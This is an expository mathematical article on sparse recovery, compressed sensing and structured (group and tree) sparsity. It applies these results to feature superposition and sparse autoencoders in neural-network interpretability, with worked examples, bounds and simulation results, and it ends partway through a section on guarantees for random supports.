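# Structured and correlated sparsity: sparse recovery and superposition when features occur together

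## Sparse recovery, superposition and the assumption of unrelated features

Sparse recovery is the problem of reconstructing a long list of numbers from a much shorter list of measurements, given that most of the numbers are zero. Engineers and mathematicians study it under the name compressed sensing and apply it to radar, imaging and radio receivers. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also use its results, because a layer seems to represent many more properties of its input than it has neurons, and any one input has only a few of those properties.

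The best-known theorems treat the nonzero entries as if they could fall anywhere in the list, but in text, images and neural activations they fall in patterns. A photograph that shows fur usually shows ears too, and a text about poodles is always about dogs. This raises the question of which theorems still hold when features occur together, and how far we can trust the methods that rely on them.

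### A layer as a set of measurements

A feature is a property of the input with a value fᵢ, which is zero when the property is absent. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. Suppose there are d features and a layer of width m, meaning m neurons. The layer stores feature i along a feature direction wᵢ, which is a list of m numbers. The activation of the layer is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

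h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … = Wf

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions, which the sparse-coding literature calls atoms. In compressed sensing, the same equation describes a measuring device, where f is the signal and each row of W produces one measurement. The idea that real layers have this form is a hypothesis and may have exceptions. For example, Shi and colleagues discuss representations of days and months that lie on a circle rather than along separate lines.

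Three features in a layer of width two make a small example. Put the directions at 120° to each other:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

If only feature 1 is active, with value 2, the activation is h = (2, 0). Its inner products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into (2, 0, 0), the correct feature values. Two dimensions can therefore store three features if only one is active at a time. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the inner products are ½, ½ and −1, so the readout finds the right two features but halves their values. If all three are active with value 1, the directions cancel and h = (0, 0). An input with no active features gives the same activation, so no decoder can tell the two apart. Whether this is a good way to store three features therefore depends on which of them occur together,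 not just on the angles between their directions.

### When a sparse vector can be recovered

The support of f is the set of features that are nonzero on a given input, and f is k-sparse if its support has at most k members. Once the support is known, f is easy to recover by keeping only those k columns of W and solving for k unknowns by least squares. Finding the support is hard. With 1,000 features and 10 active, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible supports, and no known efficient method finds the sparsest explanation of h in general.

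The usual way to avoid this problem is ℓ1 recovery, which chooses, among all vectors x with Wx = h, the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. A linear program can find it. *Mathematics of Data Science*, a graduate textbook by Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), gives a condition under which this vector is the true f. Two vectors with the same activation differ by some v with Wv = 0. If, for every such nonzero v, the absolute values of any k entries sum to less than those of the remaining entries, ℓ1 recovery finds every k-sparse vector.

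In the three-feature example, every such v is a multiple of (1, 1, 1). Any one entry is smaller in absolute value than the other two combined, so ℓ1 recovery works for all single-feature inputs. Any two entries combined are larger than the third, so the guarantee does not extend to k = 2. For example, when the input is (1, 1, 0), ℓ1 recovery returns (0, 0, −1), which has the same activation and a smaller ℓ1 norm. If the decoder may only return nonnegative values, it recovers (1, 1, 0) correctly, so the result depends on whether features can be negative.

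Checking the condition directly is hopeless for large W, so the literature uses two substitutes.

Coherence, written μ, is the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length feature directions. The review *Structured Compressed Sensing* (Duarte and Eldar, 2011) gives the classical result that ℓ1 recovery succeeds for every k-sparse vector if k < ½(1 + 1/μ). The triangle has μ = ½, which gives k < 1.5 and agrees with the calculation above. Coherence is easy to compute, but its guarantee is weak. When features far outnumber the m dimensions, μ cannot fall much below 1/√m, a limit known as the Welch bound. At width 1,024, the lowest possible μ is about 1/32, so the result guarantees recovery for at most 16 active features.

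Restricted isometry is the property that W nearly preserves the length of every k-sparse vector. In symbols, for some small δ and all k-sparse f,

(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Wf‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖²

The difference between two k-sparse vectors has at most 2k nonzero entries. If W preserves lengths at sparsity 2k, it therefore keeps any two k-sparse vectors apart, and no two of them can share an activation. Bandeira and colleagues prove that δ below 1/3 at sparsity 2k is enough for ℓ1 recovery to be exact. They also prove that a W with independent Gaussian entries, suitably scaled, has the property with high probability once

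m ≥ C · k log(d/k)

for some constant C. This is the result behind most of the optimism about superposition. The width grows in proportion to the number of active features and only logarithmically with the total number. For 20 active features, going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 candidates raises k log(d/k) from about 124 to about 216. The logarithm is roughly the price of not knowing the support, and a structured sparsity model, meaning a restricted list of allowed supports such as whole groups or connected subtrees, can lower it.

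Restricted isometry is hard to use in practice because testing a given matrix for it is NP-hard. Random matrices almost always have it, but mathematicians have found it very difficult to construct a specific matrix that provably has it for k much above √m. Researchers can quickly compute the coherence of a trained network's weights, but they generally cannot certify the stronger property of restricted isometry.

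### Superposition, interference and sparse autoencoders

For the Anthropic study *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to pass synthetic features through a narrow layer and rebuild them with one linear map and a ReLU. With five features and two dimensions, networks trained on often-active features kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. Networks trained on rarely active features kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. In superposition, feature directions overlap, usually with more features than dimensions, but a given decoder can still read the feature values to a stated accuracy. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map that reads every k-sparse input to a fixed accuracy needs a width that grows almost as k², while ℓ1 recovery needs a width that grows in proportion to k. A layer can therefore hold features in superposition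 for one decoder but not for another.

Interference is what the other active features add to the readout of one feature because their directions overlap. For unit-length directions, reading feature i by an inner product gives

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ, with the sum over all j ≠ i

The sum is the interference. Each term is the product of an overlap, which depends on W, and a feature value, which depends on the input. Even a single active feature disturbs the readouts of the inactive ones, and a ReLU removes that disturbance where it is negative. Disturbance between features that are active at the same time is harder to remove, but it isn't always harmful. If feature j is nearly always active when feature i is, j's contribution can push the readout of i towards the correct value, which is called constructive interference.

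In a trained network W is unknown, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for estimating it. An SAE is a separate network trained on activations h from one layer. Its encoder computes z = σ(Uh + b), where σ sets most entries to zero, and its decoder reconstructs the activation as Dz + c. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error together with a penalty or a cap on activity in z. Each entry of z is a latent, with its own encoder and decoder directions, and L0 is the average number of latents active per input. Researchers hope that the decoder directions match the feature directions. The researcher chooses the number of latents, so the 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4 that Shi and colleagues mention is not evidence that GPT-4 has 16 million features. An SAE also computes its latents in a single pass, without solving an optimisation problem for each input, so the theorems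 about ℓ1 recovery do not automatically apply to it.

### Guarantees for every support and guarantees for most supports

The theorem about Gaussian matrices is a uniform guarantee. Once W has restricted isometry, ℓ1 recovery works for every sufficiently sparse vector, whatever its support. The guarantee does not depend on the probability distribution over supports, so as long as its conditions are met, it holds even when features co-occur, meaning that they are active on the same input more often than independence predicts.

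One of those conditions is that the input has at most k active features, and co-occurrence affects how often this holds. Suppose there are 1,000 features, each active on 1% of inputs, so that 10 are active on average. If they are independent, fewer than 0.2% of inputs have more than 20 active features, and a guarantee for k = 20 covers nearly all inputs. If the same features instead form 20 independent groups of 50 that switch on and off together, the average is still 10, but about 82% of inputs have no active features and the other 18% have 50 or more. The guarantee for k = 20 is still valid, but it covers only the inputs with no active features.

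Average-case guarantees treat the support as random. The one in Duarte and Eldar's review assumes a fixed W, a support drawn uniformly from all sets of k features, and nonzero values drawn independently, with positive and negative signs equally likely. Under conditions on the coherence and overall size of W, ℓ1 recovery then succeeds with high probability. Up to logarithmic factors, the permitted k rises from order 1/μ to order 1/μ², which at the Welch limit means from order √m to order m. The guarantee allows recovery to fail on a small fraction of supports. The uniform draw makes all supports equally likely, so which ones fail hardly affects the probability of success.

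Whether a guarantee covers every support or only random ones matters a good deal when features co-occur. For example, 33 unit directions can have an inner product of −1/32 between every pair. They are nearly orthogonal, and a coherence of 1/32 does not rule them out, but they sum to exactly zero. Subtracting a small constant from all 33 values leaves h unchanged, and if the values are positive it lowers their sum, so ℓ1 recovery fails whenever exactly these 33 features are active. Among 10,000 features, a random support will almost never be this set, but if the 33 features form a group that is active together on 1% of inputs, recovery fails on at least 1% of inputs. A uniform guarantee for k = 33 would have excluded this W.

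The requirement of random signs also fits networks poorly. Many features of interest are either absent or present to some degree, so Elhage and colleagues give the features in their main toy models values between 0 and 1.

### Three assumptions behind the standard results

- Supports are arbitrary or random.
- W is unrelated to which features occur together.
- W is known.

Treating supports as arbitrary or random is a modelling choice that specialists in compressed sensing questioned early. Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues (2008) observed in *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* that plain sparsity treats every coefficient separately, so a large value in one place has no bearing on the values elsewhere. But in the standard wavelet description of a photograph, the large coefficients tend to form a connected tree. A uniform guarantee still holds for such structured supports, though it requires more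 measurements than necessary because it also covers supports that never occur. An average-case guarantee no longer applies, because it was derived by assuming that supports are random.

The independence of W from the data is easier to overlook, because random matrices have it automatically. Bandeira and colleagues illustrate ℓ1 recovery with a simulation of 100 features. For every combination of k and m, they placed the nonzero entries at random, drew a Gaussian W, attempted recovery, and repeated this 50 times. Recovery went from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a narrow range of widths. The randomness of W is enough to produce this result, even without random supports. The columns of a fresh Gaussian matrix are interchangeable, so any fixed support of the same size would have worked equally well.

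Many recovery theorems apply to a signal that is fixed before the random matrix is drawn. *Nonuniform Sparse Recovery with Subgaussian Matrices* (2010) defines nonuniform recovery as success for one given vector, with high probability over the draw of the matrix, and notes that this does not imply that any single matrix works for all vectors. *Quantizing Heavy-tailed Data in Statistical Estimation* (2022) states explicitly that the signal must be fixed before the matrix is drawn and that a new signal requires a new matrix. In a neural network the order is reversed. Training adjusts W to the data, including which features occur together, and the same W then serves every input. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that occurred together tended to be at right angles or side by side, and features that excluded each other tended to point in opposite directions. Such a W could be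 better or worse than a random one, depending on the data and the decoder, but theorems about random matrices can't be used to determine which.

In compressed sensing W is known, because an engineer designs the measurements, whereas in sparse coding both W and f are unknown. Interpretability research has the sparse-coding problem. Shi and colleagues stress that reading feature values through a known W is a different task from identifying an unknown W, and that reconstructing h accurately does not identify W. Co-occurrence makes identification harder still. If two features always appear together in a fixed ratio, only their combined direction appears in the activations.

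### Supports, magnitudes and directions

In this literature, "correlated features" can mean three different things, and confusing them leads to faulty arguments.

Supports are dependent when the presence of one feature changes the probability that another is present. Elhage and colleagues built a case in which only the supports are dependent. In their correlated sets, one random draw switches all the features in a set on or off together, and each active feature then gets its own independent value between 0 and 1. One can therefore infer from one active feature that the others in its set are active, but not how strongly.

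Dependence between magnitudes concerns the values of active features, and it can occur even when the supports are independent. For example, two textures might appear in photographs independently of each other, but when both are present, their strengths both vary with the photograph's contrast.

The similarity between two feature directions is a property of W, and it doesn't prove whether the features occur together. Random directions overlap a little whatever the data look like. Two features that never occur together can lie along exactly opposite directions, which gives the largest possible coherence. Conversely, when Elhage and colleagues trained a larger model on two sets of co-occurring features, they found the directions within each set nearly orthogonal.

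The feature covariance, the matrix of covariances between feature values over the data, depends on both supports and magnitudes. For two features from one of the correlated sets just described, each active on 1% of inputs, the correlation between their values is 0.75, even though their supports are identical. Among the inputs where they are active, the correlation is zero. If the values were instead +1 or −1 with independent random signs, the covariance would be zero even though the two features still always appeared together. Shi and colleagues show that, for features with mean zero, the average squared error of a linear readout depends on the feature distribution only through the covariance. A linear readout therefore has the same average error on signed features that always co-occur as on unrelated ones. ℓ1 recovery can behave differently in the two cases, because its success depends on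 the support.

### What a correlation coefficient shows about binary features

Dropping magnitudes and recording only whether each feature is active leaves binary data, for which the ordinary correlation coefficient goes by the name φ. If features A and B are active with probabilities p_A and p_B, and both are active with probability p_AB, then

φ = (p_AB − p_A p_B) / √( p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B) )

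The numerator is how much more often the two features are active together than independence predicts. The denominator depends only on how common each feature is, and it leads to some surprising values when the features are rare.

| Case | Both active | Both active if independent | φ | B active, given A | A active, given B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B at 1%, independent | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0 | 1% | 1% |
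| A and B at 1%, φ set to 0.5 | 0.505% | 0.01% | 0.5 | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| A and B at 1%, never together | 0% | 0.01% | −0.01 | 0% | 0% |
| A at 10%, B at 2%, B implies A | 2% | 0.2% | 0.43 | 20% | 100% |
| A at 10%, B at 0.1%, B implies A | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.09 | 1% | 100% |

For two equally common features, φ is informative when it is positive. If each feature is active 1% of the time, φ = 0.5 means that they are active together about fifty times as often as they would be by chance. Such correlation can severely affect superposition, even in the smallest possible case. Shi and colleagues store two binary features in one dimension along opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and read them with a ReLU. The decoder errs only when both features are active, because h is then zero. For independent features that are each active with probability p, the decoder's output explains a share 1 − p/(1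 − p) of each feature's variance. Repeating their calculation with correlated features gives 1 − φ − p/(1 − p). At p = 1%, the share drops from 0.99 for independent features to 0.49 at φ = 0.5.

When features are rare, φ cannot be strongly negative. For two features of equal frequency p, its minimum is −p/(1 − p), so complete mutual exclusion at 1% gives about −0.01. A value that small would go unnoticed in a correlation matrix, and a small sample could not distinguish it from zero. Among 10,000 inputs, two independent features would coincide once on average, and there is a 37% chance that they would not coincide at all. Exclusion has a larger effect across many features. If 100 features at 1% each exclude one another, exactly one is active on every input and k is 1, whereas if they are independent, two or more are active on about 26% of inputs. Yet the two correlation matrices differ only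 by −0.01 in each off-diagonal entry.

For hierarchical features, φ errs in the opposite direction and understates a relation that is as strong as it could be. A child feature that is active on 2% of inputs and always implies a parent active on 10% has a φ of about 0.43. If the child is active on only 0.1% of inputs, φ falls to 0.09, although the implication is still perfect. These are the highest values possible for features with these frequencies, so a fixed threshold on φ will discard the most specific features in a hierarchy. The conditional probabilities in the last two columns of the table avoid this problem, because a value of 100% in one direction and a low value in the other identifies a child and its parent, however rare the child is.

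## Group, tree and model-based sparsity: what known structure saves

A text with an active poodle feature always has an active dog feature too. A decoder that uses this rule can reject every explanation of h that contains poodle without dog. It then has fewer explanations to tell apart, so the layer can be narrower. We can calculate how much narrower using model-based compressed sensing, which Baraniuk and colleagues developed for photographs and groups of sensors. The theory assumes the most favourable case, in which the decoder has an exact description of which features can occur together.

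### A shorter list of supports

The vectors supported on a given set of k features form a k-dimensional subspace, and the set of all k-sparse vectors is the union of these subspaces, one for each possible support. A structured sparsity model includes only some of the subspaces, and we write A for the number it includes.

The model-based restricted isometry property is the ordinary inequality with the same δ, but it only has to hold for vectors f with an allowed support. Ordinary restricted isometry at sparsity 33 always excludes the earlier example of a W with 33 unit directions that sum to zero. The model-based property also excludes it if the 33 features form a group, because they can then occur together and cancel, but can permit it if they never occur together. As in the ordinary theory, recovery also needs the inequality to hold for differences between allowed vectors.

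Blumensath and Davies proved how wide a random W must be, and Baraniuk and colleagues build on their bound. A suitably scaled W with independent Gaussian entries has the model-based property with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ if

m ≥ (2 / cδ²) · ( ln(2A) + k ln(12/δ) + t )

for some constant c. Rearranging the bound shows where its terms come from:

2A · (12/δ)ᵏ · exp(−cδ²m/2) ≤ e⁻ᵗ

The exponential on the left limits the chance that W badly distorts the length of one given vector. Checking about (12/δ)ᵏ vectors is enough to cover a k-dimensional subspace, and there are A subspaces to check. Each added row of W multiplies the chance of failure by a constant below one, so the required width grows only with the logarithm of the total number of vectors to check. If every support is allowed, A is roughly (ed/k)ᵏ, where e is the base of natural logarithms, and the required width is again of order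 k log(d/k).

The guarantee holds for all allowed supports at once, so it still holds when features occur together, provided the resulting support is allowed. Guarantees for groups that activate at random are separate and weaker.

### Counting supports for groups and trees

If 64 of 16,384 features are active, specifying which 64 takes about 600 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible supports. If the features form 2,048 known groups of eight, and each group switches on and off as a whole, the 64 active features make up eight groups. Specifying those groups takes about 73 bits, so the decoder needs about an eighth as much information to identify the support.

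An eightfold reduction in the bits needed to identify the support only halves the required width, because the 64 active features still have 64 separate values. Solving for 64 unknowns takes at least 64 equations, so m cannot fall below 64 even if the decoder is given the support. The term k ln(12/δ) in the bound accounts for these values, and structure does not change it. At δ = 0.1 this term is 306, while structure reduces ln(2A) from 416 to 51, so their sum falls from 723 to 357.

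Baraniuk and colleagues give the general rate for N groups of J features, of which K groups are active. Here d = JN and k = JK. A width of order

JK + K log(N/K)

is enough, where the ordinary result needs order JK log(N/K). The logarithm now multiplies the number of active groups instead of the number of active features. Once J exceeds log(N/K), the first term dominates and the width is proportional to the number of active features. In the example the two expressions come to about 108 and 355. That is a more flattering ratio than the factor of two above, because the rates leave out the constants.

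In a tree model, a feature can be active only if its parent is. The standard example is a wavelet decomposition, in which each coefficient measures how a signal changes over one stretch and its two children measure the changes over each half of that stretch. A sharp edge produces large coefficients at every scale, which form a chain from the root to a leaf, while smooth stretches leave whole branches close to zero.

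A binary tree has at most (2e)ᵏ/(k + 1) connected subtrees with k members that include the root. This bound doesn't depend on d, the number of features in the tree, because a subtree with j members has at most j + 1 places to add the next one. The logarithm of A is therefore proportional to k, and the required width is O(k) instead of O(k log(d/k)). For 64 active features, specifying the subtree takes at most 118 bits.

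This rate depends on how many children a feature can have. With b children for every feature, ln A can be as large as about k ln(eb), so wide trees save little. For example, if a single root has 16,383 children, choosing 63 of them takes about 592 bits, compared with 600 bits without a tree. A "city" feature might have thousands of more specific features below it, and we can infer little about the savings in such a hierarchy from the result for binary trees without counting its subtrees.

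### Signals that are only approximately sparse

In a photograph, most wavelet coefficients are small but not zero. Ordinary restricted isometry handles this without further conditions, because the small leftover values can be split into k-sparse pieces and W nearly preserves the length of each. Under a structured model, some of those pieces may have supports that the model does not allow. The model-based property does not limit how much W stretches these pieces, so faint features could outweigh the strong ones in h.

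Baraniuk and colleagues add a second condition to prevent this, the restricted amplification property. It applies to models with nested approximations, meaning that the best structured approximation with 2k features contains all the features of the best one with k, and so on. One can then split f into layers: the best approximation with k features, what the best one with 2k adds, what the best one with 3k adds. For every possible j-th layer u, the property requires

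‖Wu‖² ≤ (1 + ε) j²ʳ ‖u‖²

There is no lower limit, because the decoder does not have to recover the faint features, as long as they do not grow too much. For r above zero, the upper limit loosens as j increases, because later layers are smaller. If the error of the best structured approximation falls as k⁻ˢ, the theorem sets r = s − 1. The faint features then add an error of order k⁻ˢ times a factor that grows with the logarithm of d/k.

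Groups satisfy the second condition automatically, because each layer consists of whole groups and its support is therefore allowed. Trees don't satisfy it automatically, because the features that one layer adds may be fragments of branches that don't reach the root. Even so, a Gaussian W of width O(k) satisfies both conditions with high probability.

The constants in this result are very large. The recovery theorem needs ε ≤ 0.1, and at that value the sufficient condition for trees gives a width of roughly 8,400 per active feature. The theorem therefore shows that the width need not grow in proportion to log(d/k), but not how much width is enough in practice.

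### The step that changes in the decoder

Baraniuk and colleagues modify existing algorithms to use a structured model. Their main example is CoSaMP (compressive sampling matching pursuit), a greedy method that repeatedly estimates the support, solves for the values and corrects the estimate. Each round of ordinary CoSaMP goes as follows.

1. Subtract the activation of the current estimate from h, and take the inner product of the remainder with every feature direction.
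2. Select the 2k features with the largest inner products in absolute value.
3. Add the features of the current estimate to this selection.
4. Solve for the values of all these features by least squares.
5. Keep the k largest values and set the others to zero.

Steps 2 and 5 both replace a vector with the closest sparse one. Model-based CoSaMP changes only these two steps. In step 5 it uses the closest vector that the model allows, and in step 2 it uses the closest sum of two such vectors.

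For example, suppose six features form three pairs, one pair is active, and the least-squares step returns (2, 0, 1.5, 1.6, 0, 0). Ordinary CoSaMP keeps the two largest values, which are features 1 and 4, from different pairs. The group version compares the pairs' sums of squares, 4 for the first pair and 4.81 for the second, and selects features 3 and 4.

For groups, the new operation amounts to sorting them by length. For trees it is harder, because including a large value deep in the tree means also including every small value on the path to it. An existing algorithm handles this by averaging values along branches, and finds the best subtree in time of order d log d.

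The guarantee has the same form as ordinary CoSaMP's. If W has the model-based property with δ ≤ 0.1 for sums of four allowed vectors, the error after i rounds is at most 2⁻ⁱ‖f‖ plus 15 times the length of the noise. This guarantee holds at a smaller width than the ordinary one, but only for vectors that fit the model.

### How much the structure saved in simulations

Baraniuk and colleagues tested the tree version on signals of 1,024 samples, each made of five cubic pieces with jumps at random positions. They replaced each signal with its best tree approximation, so that it fitted the model exactly, and measured it with a Gaussian W. In averages over 500 trials per setting, the tree version recovered the signals almost perfectly at m = 3k, while ordinary CoSaMP needed m = 5k.

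Their noise experiment compared the tree version with ℓ1 recovery and CoSaMP. Before adding noise, they found the smallest width at which each method recovered the signals almost perfectly. This was 3.5k for the tree version, 4.5k for ℓ1 recovery and 5k for CoSaMP, so knowing the tree saved about a fifth of the width that ℓ1 recovery needed. When they added noise, the errors of all three methods grew in much the same way.

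The tree version's advantage grows with signal length, as the theory predicts. An experiment on 50 piecewise cubic signals measured the width needed to keep the error within 2.5 times that of the best tree approximation. Each time the length doubled, the required width rose by about k for standard recovery but stayed essentially constant for the tree version.

Another test used a signal that fits the tree model only approximately, with 1,024 samples and 80 measurements. Tree-based CoSaMP with k = 26 reached a normalised error of 0.037, close to the 0.036 error of the best tree approximation of that size. Ordinary CoSaMP and ℓ1 recovery could not recover the signal accurately from so few measurements. Replacing the same step in iterative hard thresholding, a simpler greedy method, reduced its error on this signal from 0.627 to 0.080.

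The group-sparsity experiment used a signal of length 4,096 with six active blocks of 64 values and took 960 measurements, or 2.5 for each nonzero value. The block version of CoSaMP recovered the signal well. Ordinary CoSaMP returned nonzero values in the wrong places and made the true ones too small.

The tree version of CoSaMP was generally slower than the ordinary version because it has to search for the best subtree, although near m = 3k it needed fewer rounds and took about as long. The block version was much faster than ordinary CoSaMP because it sorts fewer items and needs fewer rounds.

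In all these tests, W was random and known, and the decoder used the correct structure or one very close to it. The measured savings are therefore close to the most that this kind of decoder could achieve at these sizes.

### Convex penalties for groups

Structure can also enter through a penalty, as sparsity does in ℓ1 recovery. The group lasso, which Sprechmann, Ramírez and colleagues (2010), in *C-HiLasso*, take as a starting point, chooses the x that minimises

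½‖h − Wx‖² + λ Σ ‖x_G‖, with the sum over all groups G

Here x_G is the part of x that belongs to group G, and ‖x_G‖ is its Euclidean length. If every group has one member, the penalty is the ordinary ℓ1 norm. Values of 3 and 4 add 7 to the sum if they lie in different groups, but only 5 if they share one. A nonzero value adds its full magnitude to the sum if it is the first in its group, and less if the group is already active. The penalty therefore removes entire groups, but it usually leaves every member of the remaining groups nonzero.

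When there is no noise, one can minimise the sum of group lengths among all x with Wx = h. *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals* (Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei, 2009) gives a condition under which this returns the true f. The condition uses two quantities in place of the ordinary coherence.

- The sub-coherence ν is the largest absolute inner product between two directions in the same group.
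- The block coherence μ_B compares entire groups. For two groups G and H, take the matrix of inner products between their directions, find the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and divide by J. The block coherence is the maximum of this number over all pairs of groups, and it never exceeds μ.

Recovery succeeds for every vector with K active groups if

JK < ½ ( 1/μ_B + J − (J − 1)ν/μ_B )

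Under the same condition, a greedy method that adds the best-matching group in each round picks a correct group every time and finishes in at most K rounds.

Suppose W consists of two orthonormal bases at width 1,024, giving 2,048 features in groups of eight. The coherence is then at least 1/32, and at that value the ordinary condition covers 16 active features, or two groups. The block coherence can be as low as 1/√(Jm), about 1/90.5. The directions within each group are orthonormal, so ν is zero, and at that block coherence the block condition covers six groups, or 48 active features.

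This gain shrinks quickly as the directions within a group overlap more. At the same block coherence, the condition covers four groups if ν = 0.05 and none if ν is above about 0.13. A decoder that knows W can avoid some of this loss by describing each group with an orthonormal basis for the span of its directions, solving the problem in those coordinates and converting the values back. This sets ν to zero but also changes μ_B.

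### Penalties for trees and partly active groups

Tree-structured sparsity uses overlapping groups, one for each feature, containing that feature and all its descendants. For a parent with one child, the penalty is the Euclidean length of the pair plus the absolute value of the child. A parent with value 3 has a penalty of 3 alone. If the child is already active with value 4, the penalty is 8 without the parent and 9 with it, so adding the parent increases the penalty by only 1. The penalty thus discourages children from being active without their parents, and the active features tend to form a connected part of the tree.

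Fast solvers for such problems alternate between a step that reduces the reconstruction error and a step that shrinks the values to reduce the penalty. Overlapping groups normally complicate the shrinking, because changing one group changes the others. In *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010) showed that when the groups form a tree, shrinking them one after another still gives the exact result. The computation grows linearly or close to linearly with the number of features, so the tree penalty takes about as much as the ℓ1 norm. They report that the procedure scales to millions of variables.

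Another complication is that a group may be active without all its members being active. Sprechmann and colleagues use the example of music, where only a few instruments play at a time and each sound needs only a few of the atoms that belong to its instrument. Their hierarchical lasso uses both penalties:

λ₂ Σ ‖x_G‖ + λ₁ Σ |xᵢ|

Its shrinking step applies two thresholds in turn. The first moves every value towards zero by λ₁, stopping at zero. The second reduces the length of each group by λ₂, or sets the whole group to zero if its length is less than λ₂. Both thresholds scale with the step size, which is 1 here. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the group (3, 0.5, −2) first becomes (2, 0, −1), which has length 2.24, and then about (1.1, 0, −0.55). The group (1.5, 1.2, 0) first becomes (0.5, 0.2, 0), which has length 0.54, and then becomes zero. The solution has few nonzero groups and few nonzero values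 within each.

Sprechmann and colleagues also give sufficient conditions for exact recovery. If the active groups differ enough from the inactive ones, directions in inactive groups may resemble the active directions more closely than the condition for ℓ1 recovery permits. This extra tolerance shrinks as groups get larger. Inactive members of active groups must still meet the same condition as in ℓ1 recovery. Under these conditions, the group term therefore helps the decoder find the right groups but not the right members inside them.

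Counting the possible supports shows a similar limit. If the 64 active features lie two to a group in 32 of the 2,048 groups, specifying the groups and then the members takes about 388 bits. This is fewer than the 600 needed without group structure, but far more than the 73 needed when the active groups are fully active.

### When the groups are wrong

Now suppose that the 64 active features lie in 64 different groups of eight. A group method has to select all 64 groups and estimate 512 values, of which 448 are zero, so it needs a width of at least 512. Grouping the features without regard to which ones occur together can come close to this case, since 64 active features would then fall into about 63 different groups on average.

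The table compares intermediate cases using the earlier bound without its small term t. All cases have 64 active features and δ = 0.1, and they differ only in how the active features are distributed over the groups.

| Active members per active group | Active groups | Values to estimate | Bits to choose the groups | Width bound, relative to ignoring the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 73 | 0.49 |
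| 4 | 16 | 128 | 132 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 32 | 256 | 234 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 64 | 512 | 407 | 3.8 |

A decoder that ignores the groups needs 600 bits for the support and has 64 values to estimate. By this measure, a group method helps only when active groups are at least about half full. The exact threshold depends on δ, and a stricter δ raises it because each extra value then requires more measurements.

Restricting the decoder to eight groups avoids the extra values, but then it can return at most eight of the 64 active features, however many measurements it has. Baraniuk and colleagues found that small mismatches of this kind do little harm. If f needs slightly more features than the model allows, the error grows in proportion to the part the model leaves out. For an arbitrary f, the required width goes back up to order k log(d/k), and even then the guarantee only brings the error within a constant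 factor of that of the best structured approximation, which here misses 56 of the 64 features.

### Several kinds of structure at once

When a signal has more than one kind of structure, adding up the penalties for each may reduce the number of measurements needed by no more than a constant factor compared with the best single penalty. *Simultaneously Structured Models with Application to Sparse and Low-rank Matrices* (Oymak, Jalali and colleagues, 2012) derives the minimum number of measurements that each norm needs when used alone. It then proves that, with Gaussian measurements, every weighted sum of the norms needs at least a constant times the smallest of these numbers. The result extends to other convex functions that increase with each norm.

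A signal can have two kinds of structure at once, such as a large matrix whose nonzero entries all lie in a small block of low rank. Suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a 50 × 50 block of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. The block can be described with 99 numbers. If its entries are of similar size, recovering the matrix by minimizing the ℓ1 norm takes on the order of 50² = 2,500 measurements. Minimizing the nuclear norm, the usual convex penalty for low rank, takes on the order of 1,000, and any weighted combination of the two norms still takes at least that order. A search through all matrices with both properties would take only on the order of 150 measurements, but that search is intractable in general.

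The reason is that a small number of measurements constrains the length of f only weakly. If a penalty increases steeply along f relative to its maximum rate of increase in any direction, the decoder can lower it by shrinking f and making small corrections elsewhere. All these norms increase along f to some extent. Relative to its own maximum rate, a weighted sum of them increases at least as steeply as the least steep norm in it, so adding norms cannot remove the problem.

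The result is less discouraging for groups of features. The lower bound for the hierarchical lasso is on the order of the number of active features, and every decoder needs at least that many measurements anyway. The theorem therefore does not rule out the hierarchical lasso saving the logarithmic factor. It is a serious obstacle only when the combined structure has far fewer free values than either structure alone, as with the low-rank block.

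Model-based CoSaMP does not add penalties, so this lower bound does not apply to it. Its list of supports can combine several restrictions if there is an efficient way to find the closest allowed vector.

### The decoder has to know the structure

All these methods take the structure as an input. Model-based CoSaMP needs a routine that finds the closest allowed vector, the group lasso needs a division of the features into groups, and the tree penalty needs a tree. A random Gaussian W can be chosen without knowing the structure. But a decoder that ignores the groups gains nothing from them, because supports of the same size are statistically equivalent under a Gaussian W.

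An engineer often knows a signal's structure from the physics of its source, but nobody knows the corresponding structure for the features of a trained network. Recording it would not take many bits. Assigning 16,384 features to 2,048 groups of eight takes about 155,000 bits, roughly what the decoder saves over 300 inputs when it specifies 73 bits per input instead of 600. However, the groups have to be inferred from the feature values, which researchers cannot recover from h until they know W. Autoencoders that use groups or trees therefore have to guess the structure beforehand or learn it together with the feature directions.

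## Features that fire together and guarantees for random supports

Structured decoders require information about which features occur together. Plain ℓ1 recovery does not, and it has average-case guarantees that assume the support is random. If all supports of size k are equally likely, these guarantees allow nearly m/log d active features, whereas guarantees based on coherence alone allow about √m.

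### Why some guarantees only cover most supports

The √m limit reflects real failures of ℓ1 recovery, not just a weakness of the proofs. Candès and Plan (2008), in *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ1 minimization*, give an example with signals of 256 samples. Their W contains 256 spikes, each confined to one sample, and 255 sinusoids, and its coherence is only about 0.09. The constant signal with value 1 can be written as a combination of 24 of these 511 features (16 evenly spaced spikes and 8 sinusoids) or as the sum of all 256 spikes, each with value 1. The absolute values of the coefficients sum to about 430 in the sparse version and 256 in the dense one, so ℓ1 recovery favors the dense version. When Candès and Plan added noise and used the lasso, a form of ℓ1 recovery that tolerates some reconstruction error, it selected all 256 spikes.

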